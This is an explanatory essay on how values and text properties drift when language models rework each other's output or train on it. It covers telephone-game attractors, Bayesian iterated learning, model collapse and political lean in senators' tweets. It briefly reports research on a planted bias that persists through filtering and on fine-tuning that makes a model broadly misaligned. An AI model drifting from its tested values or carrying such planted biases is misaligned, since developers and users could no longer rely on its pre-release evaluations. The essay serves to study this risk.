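# What Clément Moulin-Frier's cultural-evolution research implies for value drift in AI populations

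## Moulin-Frier's research and its first experiment with a population of language models

Cultural evolution is change over time in the information people pass to one another, such as stories, beliefs, skills and norms. The term also names the field that studies this change. Clément Moulin-Frier, a researcher at Inria, France's national research institute for computing, and his colleagues apply the field's methods to large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. They have one model write a story, give the story to another model to rework, and track how it changes over many such steps.

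The experiments by Moulin-Frier's group bear on value drift, although the group did not set out to study it. Value drift is a change over time in the values that AI systems express or act on. A developer can test a model's values before releasing it, but the result may no longer hold once models regularly read each other's messages, or once new models learn from text that older ones wrote. The group mostly measured properties of text, such as how similar two stories are, so any conclusion about values is an inference that needs its own evidence.

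### Moulin-Frier and ECOCURL

As a member of Inria's Flowers team in Bordeaux, Moulin-Frier headed ECOCURL, a project funded by the French National Research Agency. *Emergent communication through curiosity-driven multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes the project's original plan, which was to find out when populations of curious artificial agents, learning by trial and error in simulated worlds, invent ways of communicating. Language models arrived partway through the project and provided agents that already had a language. Jérémy Perez, whose doctorate Moulin-Frier supervises, took up much of the work with these models. His thesis outline, *Relier la théorie de l'évolution culturelle aux concepts et modèles* (Perez, 2023), treats a language model as a tool that takes in cultural content and produces new cultural content, after training to mimic how humans do this. Moulin-Frier moved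 to the BioTiC team at Inria Lyon in 2025 and still collaborates with Flowers.

Moulin-Frier does not appear to have written or spoken publicly about AI safety. His stated interest is in using AI as a set of computational tools for understanding our own species, which he called a "humanist perspective on AI" in *The Ecology of Open-Ended Skill Acquisition* (Moulin-Frier, 2022). He comes closest to safety in the open questions at the end of the account of ECOCURL. One is how language models bias the topics, values and styles that circulate in populations mixing people and models. Another is which network structures could counter homogenisation, a fall in the variety of what a population produces. Both are proposals for future work.

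### Three meanings of value drift

Suppose AI agents pass around and rewrite advice on whether to report a colleague's mistake. The advice may soften a little with each rewrite, until it recommends keeping quiet. The texts can drift in this way without any change to the models.

An agent that has read the softened advice may then give a different answer when somebody asks what it would do. This is drift through interaction, in which the text in front of the agent changes but its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds to text, stay the same.

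Drift can occur through training if a developer later trains a new model on the group's messages. That model may then recommend keeping quiet even in a new conversation that contains none of the old advice.

Somebody can delete a bad text or clear an agent's memory, but removing a tendency that has entered the weights takes further training. An experiment that passes stories between models with fixed weights can show drift in the texts. To show drift through interaction, the experimenter would also have to test the agents' values before and after they interact.

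### Why traditions settle

The basic experimental method is the transmission chain, which Acerbi (2022) likens to the broken telephone game in *From Storytelling to Facebook*. A first participant receives a short story and repeats it to a second, who repeats it to a third, and so on. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett ran the founding experiments of this kind. He found that what people reproduced drifted towards their own cognitive biases, as Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2026) recall in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*. Later experimenters replaced the stories with mathematical functions. Whichever function the first person saw, the chain ended up at forms that people favour, such as an upward-sloping straight line.

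That end point is an attractor, a state towards which texts (or functions, or drawings) with different starting points converge when people pass them on repeatedly. Cultural attraction theory, which the anthropologist Dan Sperber began, uses attractors as its main explanation for why traditions last. On this view, people usually reconstruct what they heard, in similar ways, rather than copy it. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a student taking notes who corrects the lecturer's spelling mistake without thinking about it. The right spelling survives because students reconstruct the word, whereas copying alone would make the mistake the new model.

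The rival account explains cultural change by selection: transmission is fairly faithful, and people adopt some variants more often than others. In *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) contrast the two accounts with two examples. Parents naming a baby choose from the names already in use, and their choices determine which names spread. Nobody who tells Cinderella repeats it word for word, yet the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother recur, perhaps because they are easy to remember.

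Selection stops once everyone in a population holds the same variant, because it needs variety to work on. A shared tendency to transform stories will keep changing a story even when everyone already tells it the same way.

Researchers disagree about how deep the disagreement goes. Claidière and colleagues regard selection as a special case of attraction. Acerbi and Mesoudi prefer to treat the two as opposite ends of a continuum, and see a difference of focus rather than a real conflict. Morin (2016), defending the attraction theorists in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, replied that differences remain. One is the attraction theorists' claim that culture spreads mainly through processes such as argument and selective trust, whose function may not be faithful reproduction.

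If non-random transformation can stabilise a human tradition, it ought to work at least as strongly among copies of one language model. Humans share only some of their biases, whereas the copies have identical weights and so share every tendency that training gave them. An attractor still needs explaining, however. Sperber argued, and Acerbi and Mesoudi repeat, that a researcher who finds one should look for the causes that bias each small change. In a population of models, possible causes include the training data, the fine-tuning and the wording of the prompt.

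### Stories in a population of ten

Attraction theorists had relied mostly on laboratory experiments and historical records, since simple computer simulations could not represent how a mind reshapes a story. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) proposed using a language model to do the reshaping. This study, which began as a hackathon project, was the start of the programme. Moulin-Frier was the senior member of the team. They used a compressed version of MistralOrca, a small model with about seven billion weights.

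Each agent is a separate instance of that model. In the first generation (one step of the experiment), every agent receives an opening prompt such as "Tell me a story". In each later generation, it receives a transformation prompt followed by the stories its neighbours wrote in the previous generation. The experimenters can also begin the prompt with a line describing a personality.

To compare stories, Perez and colleagues turned each one into a list of numbers, one for each word, with high values for words that are frequent in that story and rare in the others. The similarity of two stories *a* and *b* is then the cosine of the angle between their lists:

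sim(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The team's semantic similarity score is 0 when the stories have no counted words in common and 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions. Despite its name, the score measures vocabulary, so a tale retold in synonyms would count as a different tale. It is also a poor guide to values, because the score could barely change when a story's moral is reversed, for example if the liar prospers instead of coming to grief.

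The first run was a single chain of 50 agents. The researchers prompted the first agent for a story it would tell its child. Each later agent read the story it had supposedly heard as a child and told one in turn. The stories changed in bursts, with unaltered stretches in between. The word "magic" persisted through almost the whole chain, while "learn" disappeared after a few generations. From about generation 14 to generation 41, the stories stayed in one region of the similarity graph, which the team thought might indicate an attractor. A single chain can't confirm this, because an attractor has to draw in texts from different starting points. The group measured attractors in its later telephone game experiments.

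The remaining simulations used 10 agents over 10 generations, with five runs for each condition. One set varied whose stories each agent could read. In the fully connected network, every agent read all the others' stories. The "caveman" network had two cliques of five agents, and in the circle each agent read only its two neighbors' stories. In all three networks, stories became more similar to others in their own generation and to those in the previous generation, and less similar to the population's initial stories. These changes were fastest in the fully connected network, slower in the caveman network, and slowest in the circle.

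Perez and colleagues see this as replicating earlier findings, in both human and simulated groups, that information spreads quickly and diversity falls when the paths between members are short. In a circle of ten, the average distance between two agents is about 2.8 links, against 1 when everyone is connected. That explanation is reasonable, but the networks also differed in how many stories each agent could choose from. The default prompt told each agent to pick the two stories it preferred and combine them. An agent in the circle had only two stories to read, so it had no choice to make, while an agent in the full network chose from nine. Those nine were almost the same for every agent, and since the agents were all copies of one model, they would tend to make the same choice. Selection may therefore account for some of the speed, and the design cannot separate its effect from that of path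 length.

The wording of the prompt mattered at least as much. Besides the prompt to combine stories, the team tried prompts asking agents to make minor changes to a story, to select a story and repeat it, or to write a story as different as possible from those they received. The repeating prompt gave high similarity within and between generations. The population became steadily more uniform under every prompt except the one demanding difference, so a single sentence of instruction was enough to prevent the usual homogenisation. Agents told to be different also kept moving further from the first generation's stories, even though their instructions had been the same since the second generation.

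In the last set of simulations, the prompts assigned personalities. Agents told to pretend to be "not a very creative person" produced stories that were more alike on all three comparisons than those of agents told to play a very creative one. A population with five of each was closer to the creative population than to the uncreative one, rather than halfway between them. The team warns that it would need more simulations to draw conclusions. If the result holds, knowing how each kind of agent behaves among its own kind, and how many there are of each, would not be enough to predict how a mixed group behaves.

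Perez and colleagues concluded that such simulations are adequate for generating hypotheses about human culture, and that the course of machine-made culture will probably depend on how people instruct the agents to use what they read. They called the results a preliminary proof of concept. They also noted that the model's training data lean towards Western culture, that language models can struggle to stay in an assigned character, and that the simulation has no equivalent of a physical environment that rewards some beliefs and punishes others.

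The team's most important caveat for value drift is that the simulation holds personalities fixed. Among people, a group's culture feeds back on its members' personalities, values and preferences, and the team wrote that including this loop would help in modelling opinion dynamics and polarisation. In the experiment, an agent had the same line describing its personality at generation 10 as at generation 1. Nobody tested what it valued at either point, so the results cover drift in the texts but not drift in values through interaction.

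### What connections do for discovery

Homogenisation also has a practical drawback, because a group whose members all follow the same lead explores less. Nisioti, Risi and colleagues, including Moulin-Frier, studied this in *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024). They used Little Alchemy 2, a game with 720 items in which players combine items to make new ones, such as steam from fire and water. Six agents running on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, began with air, earth, fire and water and had 200 attempts to make as many items as they could. Each agent's prompt included the combinations its neighbours had tried and whether they had worked.

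In one arrangement, all six agents shared everything. In the other, called dynamic, they worked in pairs, and occasionally an agent visited another pair for 50 steps. The dynamic groups discovered more. Nisioti and colleagues attribute this to the branching structure of the game. To get wool, for example, a player needs both scissors and sheep, which come from separate lines of combinations. When all the agents watch each other, the whole group follows whichever branch someone opened first. Separate pairs open different branches and can combine them later.

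The dynamic groups did better only when the experimenters imposed perfect copying, adding each new item directly to the inventories of all the maker's neighbours. Without it, the GPT-3.5 agents were poor at taking up their neighbours' discoveries, and the two arrangements did equally well. The dynamic arrangement's advantage also appeared in groups of simple agents that combined items at random, so it seems to come from the network and the copying rule and to owe little to language models in particular. How fast a population converges therefore depends on how far the agents act on what they read, as well as on who can read whom.

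### Convergence without selection

The story experiments combined choosing with rewriting. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied rewriting alone. They gave a language model a short program for steering an agent around a grid, asked for a changed version, and fed that version back in, repeating this for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program, so the procedure didn't favour any of them. They counted distinct programs and distinct "skeletons", the structures left after removing details such as left or right.

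The 150 chains used 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, and 87% of them visited fewer than 20 skeletons. In those chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a skeleton that had already appeared. Many chains fell into short loops, and in the most extreme cases two programs alternated indefinitely. For comparison, Gurkan and colleagues ran chains in which a conventional algorithm replaced a random part of the program at each step, and these reached about 143 skeletons on average. Many more skeletons were therefore reachable, and the models kept returning to a few because of the way they made changes, which is the kind of cause studied in attraction theory.

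The strength of the effect varied widely with the prompt and the model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite visited 1.7 skeletons on average in 30 repeated chains when asked to "generate a program with a small mutation applied". It reached 140, about as many as the random procedure, when asked for "exploratory modifications". Instructions close in meaning could also give very different results, and the team could not predict which would. Among seven models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got stuck on a single skeleton in its most extreme case, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on reached as many as 225. The comparison between models rests on only one chain for each model and prompt, but convergence tended to be stronger in smaller models and in those without reasoning. The behaviour of a small 2023 model like MistralOrca therefore may not carry over to larger and newer ones.

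Gurkan and colleagues looked only at the form of the programs and never ran them. Two programs can have the same skeleton but behave differently, with one steering an agent into a wall and the other steering it around the wall.

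## Passing a text along a chain of models: the telephone game experiments

Measuring an attractor requires a way to tell how much the end of a chain still depends on its beginning, and many starting texts, which the single chain of 50 storytellers lacked. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) provided both in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. Moulin-Frier was again the senior author, and the paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

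### The chains

The team began with 20 human-written texts: ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments. A model received one text and an instruction, then its output went to a fresh copy of the same model with the same instruction, and so on for 50 generations. The instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. Each model had to pass on only its own new text, so in the "continue" chains the original passage was no longer part of the input after the first step.

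The six models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. They date from late 2023 to mid-2024 and are several generations behind today's models. With five runs for each combination, the experiment produced 1,800 chains and 90,000 texts.

Software scored every text on four properties. Toxicity is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the text is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Positivity is a score from -1 to 1 based on a dictionary of words with emotional ratings. Difficulty is the Gunning fog index, which uses sentence length and the share of long words to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. Length is the number of characters.

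One starting text was an angry letter to someone who had accused the writer of lying and sneered at the writer's service in Vietnam. It called the recipient an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After 50 rounds of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, the letter still broke off relations and mentioned the accusation and Vietnam, but the insults had softened into a complaint about a lack of empathy. The "inspiration" chain ended with a short essay on forming genuine connections. The "continue" chain ended with a tribute to a dead friend: "Rest easy, knowing that you are surrounded by our love and gratitude."

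### Measuring an attractor

For each model, task and property, Perez and colleagues plotted the 100 chains as points, with the value in the initial text on one axis and the value in the final text on the other. They then fitted a straight line:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

The slope *s* is the share of the difference between two starting texts that survives to the end of the chain. Now suppose that the final text starts a second chain of 50 generations, that its final text starts a third, and that the same line holds each time. After *k* chains the value is

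*L* + *s*ᵏ × (initial value − *L*), where *L* = *I* / (1 − *s*)

If *s* lies between −1 and 1, the second term shrinks towards zero and the value approaches *L*, the attractor's position. The team calls 1 − *s* the attractor's strength.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if *I* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.4 for positivity, the attractor's position is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 and its strength is 0.6. A gloomy text that starts at -0.8 moves to -0.02 after one chain, 0.29 after two and 0.42 after three. Each chain removes 60% of the text's remaining distance from the attractor. The team ran only the first of these chains, so the later ones are extrapolation.

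By this definition, all 72 combinations of model, task and property had an attractor. The attractors' strengths are more informative than their existence, which is a weak result by itself because any slope between -1 and 1 qualifies, even one very close to 1.

### What pulls, and where to

Freer instructions produced stronger attractors. Attractors were stronger under "continue" than under "rephrase" by 0.22 to 0.42 (a 95% credible interval, meaning the range that contains the difference with 95% probability if the statistical model is right), and "inspiration" fell in between. Because these tasks differ in more than freedom, the team also asked Llama3-8B to take inspiration from a text while making changes that ranged from "very minor" to "radical". Attractors grew stronger as the permitted change increased, for every property except length.

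Toxicity had the strongest attractor, very close to zero. Positivity kept much of its initial spread under "rephrase" and settled higher under the two freer tasks. Attraction was weaker in GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-70B than in GPT-3.5, Llama3-8B and Mixtral. This only partly fits the finding by Gurkan and colleagues that smaller models tend to converge more, since Mixtral is one of the larger models. The attractors' positions differed clearly between models only for positivity, where Llama3-8B settled lower than four of the others. For difficulty and length, the credible intervals are about as wide as the statistical model would have given with no data, so they can't be used to tell whether the models differ.

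The best evidence about causes is a comparison of Mixtral and Llama3-70B with their "base" versions, which had not yet been fine-tuned to act as assistants. Fine-tuning seemed to strengthen the pull towards low toxicity without much changing the level the texts were drawn to. It also made the texts settle at a shorter length and a higher difficulty. The team suggests that careful selection of training data had already made the base models mild. The comparison covers only two pairs of models, but it indicates that a developer's choices help determine where texts end up after repeated rewriting.

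When Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B took turns in one chain, the attractor was often, but not always, between the attractors of the two models on their own. As with the mixed population of storytellers, averaging the separate results does not reliably predict the mixture's behavior.

### One step and fifty

Perez and colleagues also compared the texts after one generation with those after many. In most conditions, the two distributions grew further apart as the chain went on, especially under the freer instructions. For example, the texts' difficulty hardly changed after one rewriting but changed a great deal over a whole chain.

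A small bias can have this effect through repetition alone. Suppose each step closes 5% of the remaining distance between a text and an attractor. Somebody checking one output would probably miss the change, but 50 steps would close 92% of the original distance.

Developers commonly fine-tune models on people's ratings of single responses, and most benchmarks score single responses too. Perez and colleagues conclude from their results that neither is enough to ensure safety when models work repeatedly on each other's output. In their example, Mistral-7B writes less toxic text than Llama3-8B at the first step, but after nine generations Llama3-8B's text is much less toxic, so a buyer who relied on the first step would choose the wrong model.

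This example comes from only one starting text and one instruction, "take inspiration". Across all the texts, the two models' toxicity attractors do not differ significantly, and any gap is probably below 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. So the ranking of two models can flip along a chain, but the experiment gives no reason to think Mistral-7B is generally the more toxic model over prolonged use.

In one sense, single steps do determine how a whole chain behaves, because each agent sees only the instruction and the latest text. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) treats such a chain as a table of probabilities for getting from any sentence to any other in one step. Multiplying the table by itself gives the probabilities for longer chains. Testers lack most of the table, because ordinary tests show how a model responds to texts that people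 write, whereas a chain soon consists of texts that models write. Short chains might supply much of what is missing, since the paper's forecasts from the first 10 generations agreed fairly well with its results at generation 50.

### Does a flat line mean attraction?

A slope near zero means that the starting value no longer affects the final one, but the final texts may still differ widely. If the final positivity were a random number between -1 and 1 whatever the starting text, the slope would be zero and the result would count as a perfect attractor at 0, even though the final texts were scattered over the whole range. This problem may affect one of the team's results. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, increased the measured attractor strength for "rephrase" and "inspiration" in Llama3-8B. The team interprets this as a higher temperature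 loosening the constraints of the task, but added randomness could also flatten the line.

A straight line also allows only one resting point. With both Llama models, positivity split into two peaks, so a single estimated position may fall between them, where there are few texts. If cheerful texts became very cheerful and gloomy ones very gloomy, the line would be steep, and the method would give a low estimate of attraction even though the system had two strong attractors. The low position for Llama3-8B could be partly an average of two such groups.

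Perez and colleagues checked the method by estimating the attractors from the first 10 generations and comparing them with the texts at generation 50. The distributions had moved towards the predicted positions, and the final values were less spread out where the predicted strength was high, which noise alone would not produce. But they judged the match by eye and gave no figure for its accuracy. In further checks with Llama3-8B, neither a larger set of 100 starting texts nor five rewordings of each instruction changed the estimates much. The rewording result is reassuring, because Gurkan and colleagues found that instructions close in meaning could make chains end very differently. Even with these checks, a straight line cannot properly describe scores that form two peaks. For toxicity the line is hardly needed, since the scores quickly gathered in a narrow peak around zero.

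A later experiment found convergence without relying on a fitted line. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners, from very hedged to absolutely certain, and sent each through 100 chains of 100 steps. At each step, Google's Gemini 3 Flash was told to share the important parts with the next agent. The texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness and ended within about 0.6 points of one another, around 4.4. The hedged texts moved up and the confident ones moved down, so this is an attractor in the full sense, found in a newer model and for a property that the telephone game did not cover.

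Even so, a property can settle while the wording keeps changing. When Geng and colleagues made models always choose the most probable next word, repeated rephrasing soon led to loops. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With some randomness, which the telephone game also used, more than two thirds of their GPT-4o-mini chains still produced sentences new to the chain after 450 steps. Variety could rise or fall, depending on the settings and the starting sentence. They cite the telephone game as evidence of distortion, but they think the field still lacks a standard way to describe such chains.

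### From tone to meaning

The clearest drift in the telephone game was towards harmless wording, which most developers would welcome, but none of the four scores measures a value. A courteous memo advising a manager to conceal a safety fault could score near zero for toxicity and high for positivity. Both versions of the angry letter would also improve on the original's toxicity score, even though the rephrased one kept the judgement that the recipient had behaved badly and the tribute dropped it.

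A chain can also change whom a text blames. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate texts from English into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news item began with a lorry driver fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car. After 50 rounds through Thai with Llama-3.1-8B, the party at fault had become the victim, a bus receiving $50,000 in compensation because a rock had struck it. Facts survived much better through French than through Thai, and a low temperature or a stricter prompt also slowed the loss. Mohamed and colleagues criticise the telephone game study for leaving out translation and factual accuracy, and for using only one model per chain. They cited the 2024 preprint, and the conference version does include chains that mix models.

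Ghafouri and Ferrara tested texts that were closer to values. One text set out three views on data privacy and said that each involved trade-offs. After 100 steps, fewer than one of the three views survived on average, and only 59% of the texts still acknowledged a trade-off. In another study, they passed on social media posts about leaving a job. Some of the posts expressed disgust, which carries moral condemnation. By the end, an AI judge classified only 4% of these as disgust and 61% as hope, while anger and anxiety survived in more than 90% of cases. A final instruction to share the message with a human reader then cut the surviving share of anxious posts from 96% to 27%, a much larger drop than 100 steps between models had caused.

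They found little sign of a political lean. In debates on housing and on a controversial campus speaker, arguments for and against survived about equally well. These results come from one model and one transmission instruction, and they cover only what the texts convey. Nobody asked the agents what they would favour. Ghafouri and Ferrara build on the telephone game and go further than its warning about single steps. They argue that nobody can predict such end states from single-step behaviour.

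*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), a paper by other researchers on handovers between AI agents, places the telephone game among studies of texts drifting towards attractors. It points to a different gap, which is that neither this work nor several related chain studies tested against known rules how well knowledge of a task is passed on.

### A rival account: convergence on the prior

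The attractor method estimates where texts go without saying why. Bayesian iterated learning offers a reason. In this theory each agent sees some data from the agent before it, infers a hypothesis *h* that could have produced them, and uses that hypothesis to generate data for the next agent. The agent's prior, *P*₀(*h*), is how plausible it finds each hypothesis before seeing any data. After it sees data *d*, Bayes' rule gives the updated plausibility, called the posterior:

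*P*(*h* | *d*) ∝ *P*(*d* | *h*) × *P*₀(*h*)

Every agent applies the prior, but only the first sees the original data. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain of such learners converges to the prior, as *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) recounts. The human chains that ended at upward-sloping straight lines tested this idea.

The exact end point of a chain depends on how agents choose between hypotheses. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) sets out the assumption that they pick at random in proportion to the posterior. In that case, a hypothesis with a prior of 60% ends up in about 60% of long chains. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead assume that each agent picks the most probable hypothesis. They prove that the chain then settles at a peak of the prior, so a hypothesis with only a slightly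 higher prior than the others can replace them completely.

They tested this with a puzzle in which a model works out which of five objects switch on a light. To plant a bias, they renamed one object "screen" and added to the prompt a sentence about turning off the screen after the experiment. Over generations, the models grew more confident that the screen did not switch on the light, especially when the examples contained little evidence against this.

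Ren and colleagues also tried a filter: an outside program checked each inferred rule against the eight original examples, and the model could revise the rule. With one version of GPT-3.5, the final rules explained an average of 4.8 of the eight examples without the filter and 7.7 with it. But the planted bias remained, with the screen off in 70% of the final rules without the filter and 80% with it. The researchers had chosen examples that fitted the biased rule, so it could pass the check. A filter of this kind removes only the errors it tests for, so screening what agents pass on may not prevent other kinds of drift.

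Perez and colleagues deliberately avoided this approach because they doubt that language models have priors in the way people do. They instead track a property of the text, which requires no assumptions about what an agent believes. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) use such chains to infer models' priors in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, but concede that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. That may matter less than it seems, because according to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction is enough to produce similar dynamics in learners that do not follow Bayes' rule.

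The two accounts agree on the main point, that the starting text loses its influence and the model's own tendencies take over. The Bayesian account also suggests why those tendencies have a stronger effect when the instructions are freer. A model that must preserve the meaning has to give more weight to the text it received. The account is less informative about mixed chains, because its proofs assume that all the agents share one prior.

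Ren and colleagues extend the theory to models that learn by changing their weights. They trained Meta's 2023 model Llama-2-7B for several rounds on its own answers, which another model ranked by helpfulness. The answers grew longer over the rounds because models that rank answers tend to favor long ones. Instructing the ranking model to favor concise answers slowed the growth and kept the answers helpful, but pushing too hard for brevity made them much less helpful.

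## Training models on text written by earlier models

In recursive training, each successive model learns from data that includes text written by earlier ones, so the weights change, whereas the models' weights stayed fixed in the telephone game.

*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) examines how the outcome depends on the human texts in the training data. The study comes from the Flowers team, and Moulin-Frier's doctoral student Perez is joint first author, but Moulin-Frier is not an author.

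### A loop of twenty generations

The researchers first fine-tuned a small base model on 8,000 human-written texts, such as tweets. The model then wrote new texts of the same kind, which they put into a pool with some new human ones. For the next generation, they fine-tuned a new base model on 4,000 texts drawn from the pool, then added its output and more human texts to the pool. They repeated this until they had 20 generations.

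Each base model was chosen at random from four models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters, made by Meta, Alibaba, Hugging Face and the Falcon team. No model started from its predecessor's weights, so earlier models could affect later ones only through the pool.

The synthetic-data ratio is the share of generated texts among the 4,000 that enter the pool in each generation. At a ratio of 1/4, for example, 1,000 texts are generated and 3,000 are written by humans. On a large collection of tweets, a ratio of 1/16 produced almost no change over the 20 generations. At 1/8 and 1/4, the generated tweets lost progressively more quality and variety of meaning. From 1/2 upwards, the losses levelled off.

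"Quality" here is a score from 0 to 100 given by a larger Llama model that was told to reward complex topics and advanced vocabulary. On a set of short stories, its scores correlated with people's ratings at about 0.52. The score doesn't measure whether a text is true or whether its advice is decent.

Other collections gave different results. One set of Reddit posts lost both quality and diversity, while another lost little of either. Wikipedia paragraphs lost most at intermediate ratios, which is odd because more generated text should do more damage. Kovač and colleagues suspect that models learn more readily from generated text because it already fits their tendencies. At an intermediate ratio, a model would then learn mostly from a small number of generated texts and little from the human ones. A toy simulation with a built-in preference for even numbers reproduced the pattern, but only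 when the "human" data contained no even numbers. The explanation is therefore possible, but nobody has tested it on the language models.

### How much of this is collapse?

Kovač and colleagues use "distribution shift" for a mismatch between generated texts and the human texts they should resemble, and keep the better-known term "model collapse" for harmful shifts, such as a loss of quality or diversity. Other researchers use "model collapse" less consistently. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with an image model, the error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped growing. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, but a second team looked at the same graph and said the model had not collapsed, because the error had stopped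 rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that fears that future models will become useless rest on the unrealistic assumption that new data replaces old data. In many early experiments, researchers discarded all existing data after each round and trained the next model only on its predecessor's output. On the internet, generated text accumulates alongside human text. Experiments and proofs indicate that under those conditions the average error on real data stays bounded, even if the human share of the text shrinks toward zero.

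This argument does not cover everything that matters for values. Schaeffer and colleagues expect rare kinds of data to disappear, at an unknown rate, and warn that the harm may fall on particular groups of people. A model could keep a low average error while losing uncommon moral or political views, because few texts express them. The loop built by Kovač and colleagues also accumulates data and adds fresh human text, yet it still lost diversity on some collections, which is compatible with the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues.

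A single line of models is a simplification. Kovač and colleagues tried up to 20 models per generation in a pilot and found that the synthetic-data ratio had much the same effect. A theoretical analysis, *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), concludes that models in a network collapse if they learn, even indirectly, from models with no stable source of data. A model trained entirely on generated text can avoid collapse if its teacher has stable sources.

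### Which human texts hold up

To find out why some collections resist decline, Kovač and colleagues took 800 clusters of texts, 200 from each of four collections, and ran two chains on each cluster, one at a ratio of 1/8 and one at 1/4. They then used regression to relate six properties of the human texts to the losses in quality and diversity over the 1,600 chains. Higher-quality clusters lost less quality and diversity. Clusters with more varied meanings lost less quality, while clusters with longer texts lost more quality.

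These are correlations, but the team also varied quality directly by sorting texts into quality levels. Higher-quality tweets lost a smaller share of their initial quality. The sorting made little difference for Reddit posts.

The most consistent predictor was what the paper calls lexical diversity, or variety of wording, which was associated with greater losses in 11 of the 18 regressions. The direction of this result is uncertain because the team measured lexical diversity with self-BLEU, which is higher when texts share more word sequences and are therefore less diverse. The paper does not mention inverting the score. If the team did not invert it, the result would mean that repetitive text declines faster, and the paper's suggestion to keep lexical diversity low would be bad advice. A similar doubt affects "Gaussianity", which is meant to measure how well the texts form one bell-shaped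 cluster but uses a statistic on which lower values normally indicate a better fit.

The researchers then trained models on a mixture of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs, and asked each model for all three kinds of text. Only three of the 21 statistically significant effects crossed between domains, such as from the properties of the tweets to the quality of the generated Wikipedia paragraphs. Kovač and colleagues conclude that different parts of the internet may shift largely independently.

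The numbers support this conclusion. The study could have found 36 effects within a domain and 72 across domains. If the threshold for significance was the usual 5%, chance alone would produce three or four cross-domain effects. But the result concerns quality and diversity, and separate instructions for each kind of text may have helped to keep the domains apart. Behaviour can spread more widely. For example, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it broadly misaligned (cited in Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*).

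### What a filter preserves

If good human text slows the decline, removing bad generated text might too. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* tests this with two 7-billion-parameter models over 10 generations. Each generation learned only from its predecessor's output, a harsh condition that Schaeffer and colleagues consider unrealistic. One version of the experiment kept all 50,000 generated passages, another kept a random 70%, and a third kept the best 70%. A larger model judged quality by checking whether a reader could extract answers from a passage, whether the passage was coherent, and whether its meaning survived summarising.

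The main measure was compositionality, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. In Llama 2, one of the models, compositionality started at 0.41. Without a filter, it rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. With random filtering it ended at 0.33, which is statistically indistinguishable from the unfiltered result, and with quality filtering it ended at 0.48. A filter therefore has to select for something useful, since discarding text at random did not prevent the decline.

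The quality filter did not stop every change. The share of English verbs with regular forms rose from 62% to 87% without the filter and to 71% with it. None of the three checks tested for irregular verbs, so nothing protected them. The filter that Ren and colleagues tried similarly left a planted bias in place. A filter would probably have to test for a specific value to hold it steady.

### Senators' tweets

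Kovač and colleagues came closest to studying values in an experiment on political lean. They took nearly 95,000 tweets that US senators posted in 2021 and used the larger Llama model to score each tweet from 0 (radical left-wing) to 100 (radical right-wing), with 50 as neutral. They split the tweets into left-wing and right-wing sets, then combined these into five training collections in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tweets were left-wing. They ran the loop on each collection and scored the tweets that the models wrote.

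The average lean moved in one of three ways:

| Average lean of the human tweets | Change by the last generation |
|---|---|
| Extreme left or extreme right | Moved closer to neutral |
| Moderately left | Moved further left |
| Moderately right | Crossed neutral and ended on the left |

The most extreme collections shifted furthest. Over the generations, neutral tweets became more common and extreme tweets on both sides became rarer, while the shares of moderately left and moderately right tweets stayed about the same. Neutral tweets appear to have gradually replaced the extreme ones, since non-political tweets increased only marginally.

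When Kovač and colleagues left neutral tweets out of the average, the pull to the left became clearer. They suggest there are two tendencies, one towards neutral content and one towards the left.

A single attractor slightly left of neutral would account for all three rows of the table. Suppose, with invented numbers, that neutral is 50 and a collection's average always moves halfway to 45. A collection at 80 ends at 62.5 and one at 20 ends at 32.5, so bias is reduced in both. One that starts at 48 ends at 46.5, further from neutral, so its bias is amplified. One that starts at 52 ends at 48.5, on the other side of neutral, so its bias is reversed.

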